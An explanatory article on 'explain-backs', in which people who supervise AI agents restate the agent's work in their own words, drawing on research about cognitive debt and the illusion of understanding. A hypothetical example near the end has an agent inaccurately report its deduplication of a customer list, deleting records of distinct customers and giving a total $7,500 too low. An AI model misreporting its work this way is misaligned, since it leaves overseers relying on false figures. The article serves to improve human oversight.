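# Asking people to explain an AI agent's work back, as a test of whether they understood it

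## What is an explain-back, and what is it meant to find out?

In an explain-back, someone who has handed work to an AI system is asked to explain in their own words what the system did, how, and why. Somebody then compares the explanation with the work. This tests the person's understanding, so they can fail even when the work has nothing wrong with it.

An explain-back is meant for ordinary situations like this one. Suppose an online shop has been charging some customers twice, and the head of its small software team gives the problem to an AI agent. Forty minutes later the agent reports, in one paragraph, that it has added protection against duplicate charges to the payment step, using a list of recent charges, and that all the tests pass. She finds the paragraph clear and approves the change. The next morning a colleague asks why the program keeps its own list when it could check with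 the payment company whether the customer has already paid. She doesn't know, because she had read about the list without wondering about it.

Here, an *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with little direction between them. The *supervisor* is the person, not necessarily a manager, who assigned the task or who answers for its result. Agents often stop to ask their users for approval, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. The *summary* is the agent's own written account of what it did. The *judge*, a colleague or another AI model, decides whether the supervisor's explanation is good enough.

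The shift from doing work by hand to supervising it is easiest to measure in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells the model and did the counting itself, and the figure measures only who wrote the code. But the company also says its engineers now direct and review where they used to type, and one employee wrote in an internal discussion that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

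### Four things to understand

The question "Do you understand it?" is too broad to be very useful, because a supervisor may know one part of the work well and know nothing about another.

She may know *what changed*: the shop now refuses a second identical charge within 24 hours. She could repeat most of that from memory after reading the summary. To explain *how it works*, she also needs to know that the browser sends two requests when a customer presses the button twice. The program checks its list before each charge, so on the second request it finds the entry from the first. To explain *why this way*, she needs to know that this shop's payment company updates its records a few seconds late, so checking there would miss the second press of a double click. To explain *what would make it fail*, she needs to see that two requests might arrive so close together that the program checks the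 list for both before recording either, or that a customer might really want a second identical order that afternoon and be refused.

Others have drawn up similar lists. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt*, draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who saw a program as a theory in its developers' minds. That theory covers what the program does, how it carries out the developers' intentions and how it can change. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, most of them articles by working developers. According to one source, the author of a change should be able to explain "the happy path, the failure modes, and why this approach was chosen". The happy path is the case where everything goes as intended. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) sets a longer list for students who supervise agents, which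 includes the agent's permissions, the side effects of its changes and a plan for recovery.

Answers to the question of why are harder to check than answers to the other three. A judge can read the code to see what changed and how it works, and can test for a failure by trying to provoke it. But the reason for a choice may appear nowhere in the finished work. Storey (2026) observes in *Cognitive Tours* that source code often holds no trace of the ideas its makers discarded. If the agent left no record either, a supervisor who cannot give the reason may have been careless, or there may have been no reason for her to find.

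Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that a usable reason, unlike filler, should state what condition would have changed the choice. "The payment company's records run late" passes, because the query would have been the simpler choice if the records were instant. "It seemed more robust" fails because it gives no such condition. Lumbroso wrote the rule for the records that people and agents keep of their decisions, but it applies equally well to a supervisor's spoken or written answer. He concedes that anyone can invent a condition, though an invented one at least gives the judge something to test.

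How much a supervisor needs to explain depends on what they will have to do next. A judge who hasn't decided this beforehand will end up grading how well the supervisor speaks. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, judge comprehension relative to the task a developer is pursuing, and the same standard makes sense here. The engineer the shop will call when payments stop at midnight needs to know about the two simultaneous requests. The owner, who will never open the code, mainly needs to know that some honest customers will be refused.

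### What it resembles

Even a good explanation from an agent can't substitute for one from the supervisor, because it is part of the agent's output and doesn't show whether she understood the work. Lumbroso gives the example "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version" (a merge conflict arises when two people, or agents, have changed the same lines). One agent may produce that sentence as a true account, and another may produce the same sentence as a gloss that heads off further questions. A supervisor who has memorized the gloss can recite it perfectly. The judge therefore has to compare her explanation with the work itself, because comparing it with the agent's summary would test only her memory.

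Approval is even weaker evidence of understanding. Lumbroso points out that a person who understands nothing about an agent's output can satisfy any rule that requires only a yes or a no. He grants that a one-word approval can also follow an hour of careful thought, so a click on "approve" doesn't show whether the supervisor understood the output.

A quiz comes closer, but whoever writes the questions has already decided what matters, and the wording gives some of it away. A supervisor who is asked "What happens if two requests arrive at the same moment?" learns that simultaneous requests are a problem. In an explain-back she has to think of them herself, and if she leaves them out, the judge can notice and ask a *follow-up question*, which is about whatever the first explanation missed or got wrong. But explain-backs are harder to mark consistently, because two judges who would agree on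 the score of a multiple-choice quiz may well disagree about a paragraph of free explanation.

Storey's Cognitive Tours, a prototype tool for documenting software, has a function that is close to an explain-back but not quite one. It looks for recent decisions missing from the project's records and asks the developer, "What was decided, in your words?", why the decision was necessary, and what else they considered. The answers become part of the project's map, but nobody grades them. Storey suspects that the effort of answering helps the developer as well as later readers, but says she has not yet tested this.

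Similar techniques have long been used outside software. In medical *teach-back*, a clinician asks patients to restate in their own words what they have been told, and corrects any misunderstanding before they go home. Pilots and radio operators repeat instructions back to the sender, which checks only that the message was received correctly. A pilot who reads back "descend to three thousand feet" should change nothing, but an explain-back that repeated the summary word for word would be worthless. An oral thesis defence, like an explain-back, includes open questions and follow-ups, and examiners use it partly to satisfy themselves that the candidate understands the work under her name. However, the candidate is supposed to have done that work herself, whereas an agent's supervisor is openly explaining work the agent did.

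### Measuring understanding and producing it

People ask for explain-backs for two purposes, often both at once. As a *measurement*, an explain-back is meant to show whether a supervisor understands a particular piece of work. As an *intervention*, it is meant to help her understand the work better than she would have if nobody had asked. An explain-back could succeed at one purpose and fail at the other, just as a driving test can assess drivers without teaching them to drive.

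To show that explain-backs measure understanding, a researcher has to compare them with something other than an explanation. The natural choice is a *performance test*, a task that a person can do only by using the understanding, such as repairing a fault or predicting a result. Oertel and colleagues used such a test in an experiment with 35 participants. They planted errors in short programs that the participants had written themselves, produced with a language model or never seen before, and recorded how many errors each person found and how quickly. They did not score explanations, but a study of explain-backs could add that step. If people who explain well also find more of the errors than people who explain badly, the explanations carry information about understanding. The researcher would then count the *false passes* (accepted explanations from people who do not understand) and the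 *false fails* (rejected explanations from people who do).

Testing the intervention claim, that explaining the work improves people's understanding of it, requires a different design. The researcher randomly assigns people either to explain the work or to spend the same time on something else, and later gives everyone the same performance test. The quality of the explanations hardly matters, because someone might explain badly, go back to the files out of embarrassment and learn far more. The choice of comparison group is very important, because ten more minutes with the code would probably help anyone, whether or not they had to explain it.

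In daily use the two purposes interfere with each other. Suppose the head of the shop's software team stumbles over the colleague's question, reopens the code for a quarter of an hour and then answers well. The request has worked as an intervention, but it has produced two measurements, and only her first response shows the judge what she knew when she approved the change. Many of the "comprehension gates" in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues, rules that forbid developers to merge code they cannot explain, are supposed to both hold back code that nobody understands and make somebody understand it. The review collected practitioners' recommendations but did not test whether the gates do either.

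### Why want the understanding at all

In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Geoffrey Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, separates two reasons for understanding what an agent has made. One is to verify that the work matches the request and is sound, which he calls a "thumbs-up / thumbs-down question". The other is to participate. A project runs through many rounds with an agent, and a person who doesn't understand the concepts the work is built on will have little to contribute to the next round. This gives a supervisor a reason to understand the payment step even if it works. The programmer Willison (2026), who heard Litt's talk, took from it that one has to understand the code deeply enough to keep working on it with the model.

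Litt emphasises participation rather than verification as the reason for people to understand an agent's work, because agents keep getting better at checking their own work. Anthropic's experience partly supports him. The company ran an automated Claude review over its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the review would still have missed the other two thirds. Human verification is therefore still useful, even if it is becoming a weaker reason to insist that people understand everything.

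The two reasons also require different knowledge. To approve the payment fix, the supervisor mainly needs to know what changed and what would make it fail. To decide what the shop should build next (instalments, say, or a one-click reorder button), she needs to know how the list of recent charges works and why it is there, since a reorder button would conflict with it. Litt argues from his own practice and offers no measurements. He admits that he can fool himself about what he has taken in from reading, so he sets himself a short quiz.

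When nobody has this knowledge, the result is now called *cognitive debt*, a growing gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. The term is modeled on "technical debt", the future work created by shortcuts in the code. Storey's example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey asked them to explain their work, she discovered that none of them could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. This is a single anecdote, and *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds that the team had not written down its reasons either, so forgetting and poor record-keeping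 both played a part.

The debt can build up quickly, even for someone who studies it. While working on Cognitive Tours, Storey made more than twenty changes with AI help in one evening and recorded none of them in the project's map. The next day, the top item in the tool's audit was a decision that contradicted an older one still on record. A new colleague who relied on the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

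Writers disagree about whose debt it is. Storey treats it as a property of a team and stresses that no single person has ever had to understand a whole system. Oertel and colleagues define an individual version, a person's insufficient comprehension of a system for a specific task. Others prefer the terms "comprehension debt" or "epistemic debt", with slightly different emphases. The difference between team and individual debt matters for explain-backs because a judge questions one person at a time. A supervisor who cannot explain the payment step is in a far better position if she knows which colleague can than if nobody on her team can, but an explain-back with her alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

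Storey reports the view that understanding AI-generated changes is often unnecessary, just as managers have always had to trust the people who work for them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a manager can usually ask the employee about the work a month later. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues notes that when a coding session with an AI ends, the knowledge in that session's context is "simply gone", unless someone has saved it. Storey's own proposal is that at least one human on the team should fully understand an AI-generated change before it ships.

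## Why can someone read the agent's summary and still not understand the work?

Storey's proposal that one person should fully understand a change before it ships will only work if that person can tell whether she understands it. People often misjudge their own understanding, particularly of how things work. The head of the shop's software team followed every sentence of the agent's paragraph about duplicate charges, and that felt like understanding the payment step.

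### Finished work, little understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Trio is for programs that do several things at once, such as running a timer while other functions work. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. The other 26 worked without AI. Everyone had at most 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible. Then they all took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI, that covered its concepts, what pieces of code do, and errors in code.

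The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which researchers usually call medium to large. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen held a fellowship, gives averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant didn't clearly save time. People took about 23 minutes on average with it and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This was partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. The assistant did help people finish, as everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the others ran out of time.

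The gap was widest on the questions about errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. A supervisor who receives finished work hasn't dealt with any of the errors the agent ran into while doing it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

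| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
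| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last rows are the most interesting for a supervisor because both groups let the assistant write the code. The people in the last row then questioned the assistant until they understood the result, which took them four or five minutes longer. But there were only two of them, and they chose to ask questions. People who are curious or already good at programming may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes, so the table doesn't show that someone in the first row would have scored 86% if told to ask.

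The experiment differs from supervising an agent in two ways. The quiz tested general knowledge of Trio, whereas an explain-back covers one particular piece of work, and the participants used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because writing questions takes some thought and an agent needs fewer of them, but they didn't test this. The participants who had the assistant also had some sense of what they had missed, since they reported learning less than the others did.

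Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the shop's, in which participants changed an existing program they didn't know. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to a sports application with about 3,800 lines of code. They built the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside the editor. After each feature they took a comprehension test worth 15 points. In one question they had to predict how the application would behave without a certain block of code, and in another they had to say where to look for the cause of a bug.

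With Copilot, the students completed the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were similar, at 7.27 with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension, and said Copilot had reduced the job to "copying and pasting the first solution it gave, which was the correct one".

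With 15 students, Qiao and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the loss that Shen and Tamkin found. The fixed order also makes the two scores harder to compare. The students already knew the application by the time they used Copilot, which should have raised their second score, but they may also have been tired. In both experiments, people could produce working code without a matching understanding of it, so a supervisor can't take a successful result as a sign that she understands how it came about.

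Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the most when working with Copilot with the seven who understood the least. On average, the first group went back to look at the code after writing some of it 10.8 times, and the second group 2.3 times. The second group spent 24% of its time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the first. Reading these responses is the closest thing to reading an agent's summary that either experiment measured. But the weaker students may have needed the responses more, so the comparison doesn't show that reading them reduced understanding.

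### The illusion of explanatory depth

Neither experiment explains why a person would think she understood something when she didn't. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works but become less confident when they try to explain it.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiments. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Then they rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding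 again, their ratings were lower than before they tried to explain.

Ratings dropped by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49), a figure that later researchers calculated from two of the original studies. This is a moderate effect, so some people's ratings probably barely changed.

The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003) writes that people rate their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures fairly accurately and aren't surprised by what they turn out to know. The difference also shows that the drop didn't happen just because being tested makes people more modest. That effect alone should have lowered their ratings by the same amount for every kind of knowledge.

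Mechanisms differ from simple facts partly because they can be understood at several levels, and people mistake one level for another. A person either recalls the capital of Peru or doesn't, but picturing a zipper opening and closing feels like knowing how its teeth lock. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes this mistake as assuming that if you understand what you can observe, you also understand the mechanism underneath. Everyday language makes the mistake easier. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person with a new Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" to find out how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio carries sound.

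If someone asked the head of the software team whether she knew how the payment fix worked, she might sincerely say yes because she knew what it did.

When Rozenblit and Keil warned participants that they would have to explain some of the items, their ratings of their own understanding still fell, but by less, according to a passage quoted in a blog post, Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). So a supervisor who knows she will have to explain the agent's work back will probably judge her understanding a little more cautiously, but still too generously.

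Other studies have found the illusion in many groups and with many subjects. Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades and found it clearly in second and fourth graders, who overrated their understanding of mechanical devices and noticed this when they tried to explain them. Gaviria and Corredor list further studies on government policies, social systems and everyday devices. They also cite a study that found the illusion in experts. University graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. If this holds for software teams, an experienced engineer may be more likely to overrate her understanding of the payment step than the shop's owner, who never thought he understood it.

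The illusion is better established than its cause. Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people overrate their understanding when they judge quickly and without analysis. To test this, they had 255 students rate their understanding of events in their country's history. They gave some of the students a heavier mental load, with harder patterns of dots and syllables to remember and time pressure on their answers. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion, but in a later, exploratory analysis, the students who did worse on the memory tasks also overrated themselves more. Gaviria and Corredor say that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

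### Recognising an explanation and producing one

A reader only has to recognise that each sentence makes sense, because the text supplies the next idea. To explain the work, she has to produce the ideas herself, put them in order and supply the connections between them.

In the shop's case, the supervisor can read "using a list of recent charges" and recognise it as a sensible way to prevent duplicates without thinking about the order of the steps. To explain it, she would have to say when the program checks the list and when it adds an entry, which might lead her to the problem of simultaneous requests.

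Feeling that you know something is a poor guide to whether you can produce it. *The Flatland Fallacy* cites work in which people felt strongly that they knew something they then failed to recall. An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, asked people whether they could explain several scientific concepts and then tested them. More than 70% said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick out the scientifically accepted definition and explanation from three options for each. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, which over 70% said they could explain and at least 63% answered correctly. People only had to recognise the right answers in this test, and they would presumably have done worse if they had had to write them.

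Gaviria and Corredor explain that people use cues to judge how well they know a subject, rather than searching their memories for everything they know about it. One cue is *fluency*, the sense of how easily the mind is handling something, which is why a clear text feels understood. People expect to remember less of material that is hard to process, and they are often right, so fluency is a reasonable cue for someone studying a textbook.

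Ease of reading is a much worse cue to understanding for someone who didn't do the work. How easily she reads the summary depends largely on how well it is written, and a language model can write a smooth paragraph about a simple change or a complicated one. If she had written the payment code herself, she would have had some trouble with the payment company's late records and learned from it that this part was difficult. She doesn't get that signal from reading the summary, even if every word is true.

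Cues other than fluency can also mislead people. Gaviria and Corredor report that people are more likely to overestimate their knowledge of a topic when they think others in their community understand it, or when someone tells them that it falls within their expertise. Both are normal for the head of a software team. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. A supervisor might do this when the agent's chat window is open and they could ask it about the list at any time. The suggestion comes from an essay that draws on earlier studies, and nobody has shown that it applies to people who supervise agents.

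### How well people judge what they have just learned

To find out how far a feeling of understanding can mislead someone, researchers need to measure the feeling and the knowledge separately. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) did this in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, in two experiments with future primary school teachers at a German university. They used a video, but watching it is similar to reading a summary because both give people someone else's short, clear explanation.

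All the students watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. They then rated on a five-point scale whether they had understood the concept and whether they needed to learn more, and they took a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen group also spent up to 30 minutes between the video and the test applying what they had learned to new examples, such as a car driving uphill with friction.

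After the video alone, the students who felt they had understood more did know slightly more, but the connection was weak (r = 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their ratings could account for about 4% of the differences in test scores (the square of the correlation). A teacher who used the ratings to decide who needed more help would have done little better than picking students at random.

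The task made people less sure of their understanding. Their average rating fell from 3.60 to 3.30, well below that of the students who had only watched the video (*d* = 0.65). Their ratings also correlated more strongly with their knowledge than the other group's did, at 0.36. But the test detected no gain in knowledge from the half hour they spent working with the material. They answered 49% of the questions correctly, and the other group 50%.

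Part of the fall in ratings may come from how Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer measured it. They changed some of the statements after the task, so students who had first rated whether the video was easy to understand then rated whether the task was easy to understand. A hard task could lower that rating without making students doubt what they knew about energy.

The second experiment is more useful for designing an explain-back, because it compared two kinds of task. One group applied the ideas to new examples, as before. Another group restated the video by naming the characteristics of energy it had covered, explaining them again and describing one of its examples in their own words. Afterwards, only the group with new examples rated its understanding significantly lower than the students who had just watched the video. The students who restated the video gave an average rating of 3.53, almost the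 same as the 3.57 from those who had just watched it.

So putting an explanation into one's own words may not reveal a gap if the explanation is still fresh and the example is the same. A supervisor who rephrases the agent's paragraph about the list of recent charges could come away as confident as before. If she had to say what would happen to a customer who orders the same gift twice in one afternoon, she would have to apply the explanation to a case the paragraph doesn't mention. This is an inference from physics students to software, and the evidence is weakened by the second experiment, where, unlike in the first, neither task produced a significant correlation between what the students believed they knew and what they actually knew straight afterwards.

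A month later, the students who had done either task judged their own understanding much more accurately. Their ratings now correlated with their test scores at 0.50, compared with 0.03 for those who had only seen the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer think people may need time before they can judge their understanding well. They may be right, but most of the students had dropped out by then, leaving roughly 15 in each group, which is too few to settle the question. The video-only group had also known less about energy from the beginning. It would be interesting to know whether a supervisor judges her understanding more accurately the next morning than right after reading the summary.

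Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also found that the students who knew the least overrated themselves the most. This could be a concern for supervisors who are new to a system, though some of the effect is probably a statistical artefact. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that such patterns arise partly from regression to the mean. The lowest scorers on a test include some who were just unlucky that day, and their self-ratings will look too high even if they were accurate.

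### When an AI writes the explanation

Researchers studying explanations of AI systems ran into the same problem before agents were common. These explanations show why a model made a prediction, such as which facts about a patient led it to predict diabetes. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who were shown such explanations felt they understood the model but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

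A later paper, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), reports a similar result. Participants tried to predict what a system that classified the sentiment of sentences would do. They got worse at this as the researchers added noise, yet they went on rating the system as equally predictable. The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive or negative and mistook this for knowledge of the system. A supervisor can easily make a similar mistake if she knows how she would have prevented duplicate charges and reads the agent's summary with that solution in mind.

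Explanations written by language models can also strengthen the feeling of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared how people responded to diagrams of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without a language model's written explanation. With the text, people felt they understood more and trusted the system more, and the statistics suggested that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. The studies by Chromik and colleagues and by Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer give reason to doubt that this feeling is reliable.

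*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong. Each of 125 high school graduates saw an AI's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

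Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the answers a person accepted that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Half the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

Overall, participants who read summaries judged 56.2% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. The summaries helped least when people thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time. On those problems, readers of summaries were right 51.8% of the time, with a false trust rate of 44.9%. The other three kinds of explanation all led to better judgements, and the arguments for and against did best, with 64.0% correct and 35.7% false trust. Palod and colleagues call the summary the most detrimental explanation for these unsure users. But people who saw no explanation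 did worse still, with 47.4% correct and 51.0% false trust, so the summaries helped a little rather than misleading people, though they helped less than the other explanations.

More worryingly, participants' sense of having understood strongly influenced whether they accepted the AI's answer but had almost no effect on whether they judged it correctly. When they said a summary had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 77.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% when they said it hadn't. Yet their judgments were correct about equally often, 57.0% of the time in the first case and 58.3% in the second.

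Each kind of explanation had only 25 participants, and the groups got smaller when Palod and colleagues divided the answers by familiarity or helpfulness, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Participants also had no way to check an answer, while a supervisor in an office can usually open the files or ask a colleague. The results apply best to supervisors who don't make those checks after reading a convincing summary.

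*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues that even clear explanations can mislead, because people extend them to things they don't cover. Someone who learns that glucose was the main reason for one patient's diabetes prediction may conclude that glucose matters most for every patient. Similarly, the shop's supervisor read that "all the tests pass" and may well have assumed the tests covered two simultaneous requests. Xuan and colleagues suggest adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely wrong conclusion, but they have not yet tested this with users.

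Someone can fail to understand the work because they misread the summary or because the summary left something out. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that researchers usually check whether people can predict a model's behaviour or spot its errors, and that neither check directly shows whether they understood the explanation itself. If a supervisor thinks the program checks earlier charges with the payment company, she has misread the summary and should read it again. If she knows about the list but not why it is there, rereading won't help, because the agent left the reason out.

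### What a drop in confidence doesn't reveal

A judge could copy Rozenblit and Keil's procedure by asking the supervisor to rate her understanding of the payment step, having her explain it, and then asking for a second rating. If the rating fell, she would learn that she had been too confident, which is worth knowing. But the ratings wouldn't show either of them which facts she was missing.

The drop may not be specific to the payment step. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding for an unrelated one. If that applies here, a supervisor who had just failed to explain a zipper might also rate her understanding of the payment step lower. A failed explanation seems to teach people, in part, that they generally understand less than they thought.

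It matters what people are asked to explain. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how government policies work, which weakened their illusion of understanding and made their opinions more moderate (Kling reproduces the abstract in his blog post *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). Asking people to list their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy had no such effect. So "Why are you happy with this change?" is probably a poor question to ask a supervisor, since she can answer it with reasons she already has. "What does the program do when the second request arrives?" is harder to answer without knowing how the program works.

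But even with the right question, the rating is a crude measure. Imagine three supervisors who each rate their understanding at six out of seven. The first explains everything correctly but hesitates over the simultaneous requests and lowers her rating to four. The second wrongly believes that the program checks with the payment company, gets stuck, and also lowers her rating to four. The third believes the same thing but explains it fluently and stays at six. By their ratings, the third understands the payment step best and the other two understand it equally well. The judge would have to compare their explanations with the code to see that only the first is right.

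## How is an explain-back carried out?

Before comparing an explanation with the work, a judge has to get one that shows what the supervisor really knows. Clinicians face the same problem with patients, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes detailed guidance on teach-back, most of which also suits an explain-back. The main difference is that clinicians check how well they themselves explained something, whereas a judge asks about work that an agent did and described.

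The judge chooses which of the agent's decisions to ask about, then asks the supervisor an open question while the summary is out of sight. She compares the answer with the work itself and asks follow-up questions about anything missing or wrong. If the supervisor still doesn't understand something, the judge explains it in a different way and asks again. She then writes down whatever is still unclear.

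Suppose a sales manager has a list of 1,000 customer records showing what each customer spent last year, $500 on average. Some customers appear twice, so he asks an agent to clean the list and add up the spending. The agent reports that it removed 60 duplicate customers by matching email addresses, and that the remaining 940 spent $470,000. But only 45 of the deleted records were duplicates. The other 15 belonged to different people who shared an office email address with someone still on the list. The deleted records also average $500, so the correct total is 955 × $500 = $477,500, and the agent's total is $7,500 too low. The manager is about to send the agent's total to the finance department, and a colleague acts as the judge.

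### Choosing what to ask about

An agent may make dozens of small decisions in one task, and a judge could spend longer asking about all of them than the agent spent on the work. A decision matters if a different choice would have changed something the supervisor relies on. The order in which the agent sorted the customers doesn't affect the total, but the rule for deciding whether two records belong to the same person does.

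The judge has to look through the work itself before she chooses which decisions to ask about. If she relies on the agent's summary, she will never ask about a decision the agent left out.

It also makes sense to focus on what is new. According to AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings*, teach-back helps most when a clinician introduces something new, such as a diagnosis, medicine or device. If an agent cleaned the manager's list by the same rule every month, the manager wouldn't need to explain it back every time, but he should explain it again if the agent changed it.

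For long conversations, AHRQ recommends "chunk and check", in which the clinician explains a small part and asks the patient to teach it back before moving on. A judge can do the same with a long task by asking about one stage at a time. Otherwise, a misunderstanding about the first stage may make the supervisor's account of all the later ones wrong, and the judge will have trouble telling where it began.

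### Asking for the explanation

The judge asks the manager to close the summary, because otherwise he could read it back with a few words changed. He may still open the customer list. AHRQ stresses that teach-back doesn't test memory, so patients may look at a handout as long as they use their own words and don't read it aloud. Likewise, a supervisor who understands the work shouldn't be marked down for forgetting a number. But if he has to search the files for the answer, the judge should note that he found it during the explain-back.

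The question has to be open-ended. AHRQ doesn't count "Do you understand?" or "Does that make sense?" as teach-back questions, because patients are likely to say yes whether or not they understand. According to AHRQ's *Tool* for teach-back, some patients mistakenly think they understand, and others are embarrassed to admit that they are confused. The *Teach Back Guide* (2025) recommends questions that begin with "what" or "how".

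One of AHRQ's sample questions is "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" The judge could adapt it by asking the manager, "What will you tell finance if they want to know where this figure comes from?" Finance hasn't read the summary, so he has a reason to explain more than he would to a colleague who has. He can answer aloud or in writing.

AHRQ also tells clinicians to make clear that they are checking how well they explained things, so that patients don't feel ashamed of a wrong answer. A judge can similarly, and honestly, tell the manager that the agent may have left something important out of its summary. But if he has to pass before he can send the figure, it would be false to tell him that it isn't a test.

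Some poor answers come from a poorly worded question. Some students describe program code line by line when the teacher wanted its overall purpose, and *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that some of them misread the instruction. A supervisor could likewise take "Explain what the agent did" as a request for a short recap. The question "How did the agent get from 1,000 records to $470,000?" makes it clearer that the judge wants the steps.

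### Comparing the answer with the work

The manager's first answer is, "It found 60 duplicate customers from their email addresses and took them out. That leaves 940, and together they spent $470,000."

The manager's answer matches the summary in every detail, so he may only be repeating it. AHRQ warns that patients who parrot a clinician's words may not have understood them. The judge opens the file of deleted records and sees that some of them have a different name from the record the agent kept. The manager has described the rule correctly, but he is wrong that it found 60 duplicates. A judge who had only the summary would have accepted his answer and made the same mistake as the agent.

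When the work is code, part of this comparison can be automated. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which students explain a short function in plain English, a language model writes new code from the explanation alone, and tests check whether the new code behaves like the original. A judge could try this with the customer list by giving the manager's explanation to a second agent and seeing which records it deletes. The second agent would probably match the email addresses and delete the same 60. The explanation would pass as an account of what the first agent did, but the judge would not learn whether the manager knew why the agent chose to match on email addresses or when that rule would fail.

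The judge also needs to know enough to spot a problem. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students. It observes that students need subject knowledge to find errors in AI-written code, but often turn to AI because they lack that knowledge. A judge who knows no more than the supervisor may miss the same errors.

### Following up and correcting

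A follow-up question gives the manager a chance to say something he knew but didn't mention. It should direct him to what he left out without giving him the answer, so the judge doesn't mention shared addresses. She asks, "What has to be true for two records with the same email address to belong to the same customer?"

"Everyone has to have their own address," he says, and then, "I don't know whether they do."

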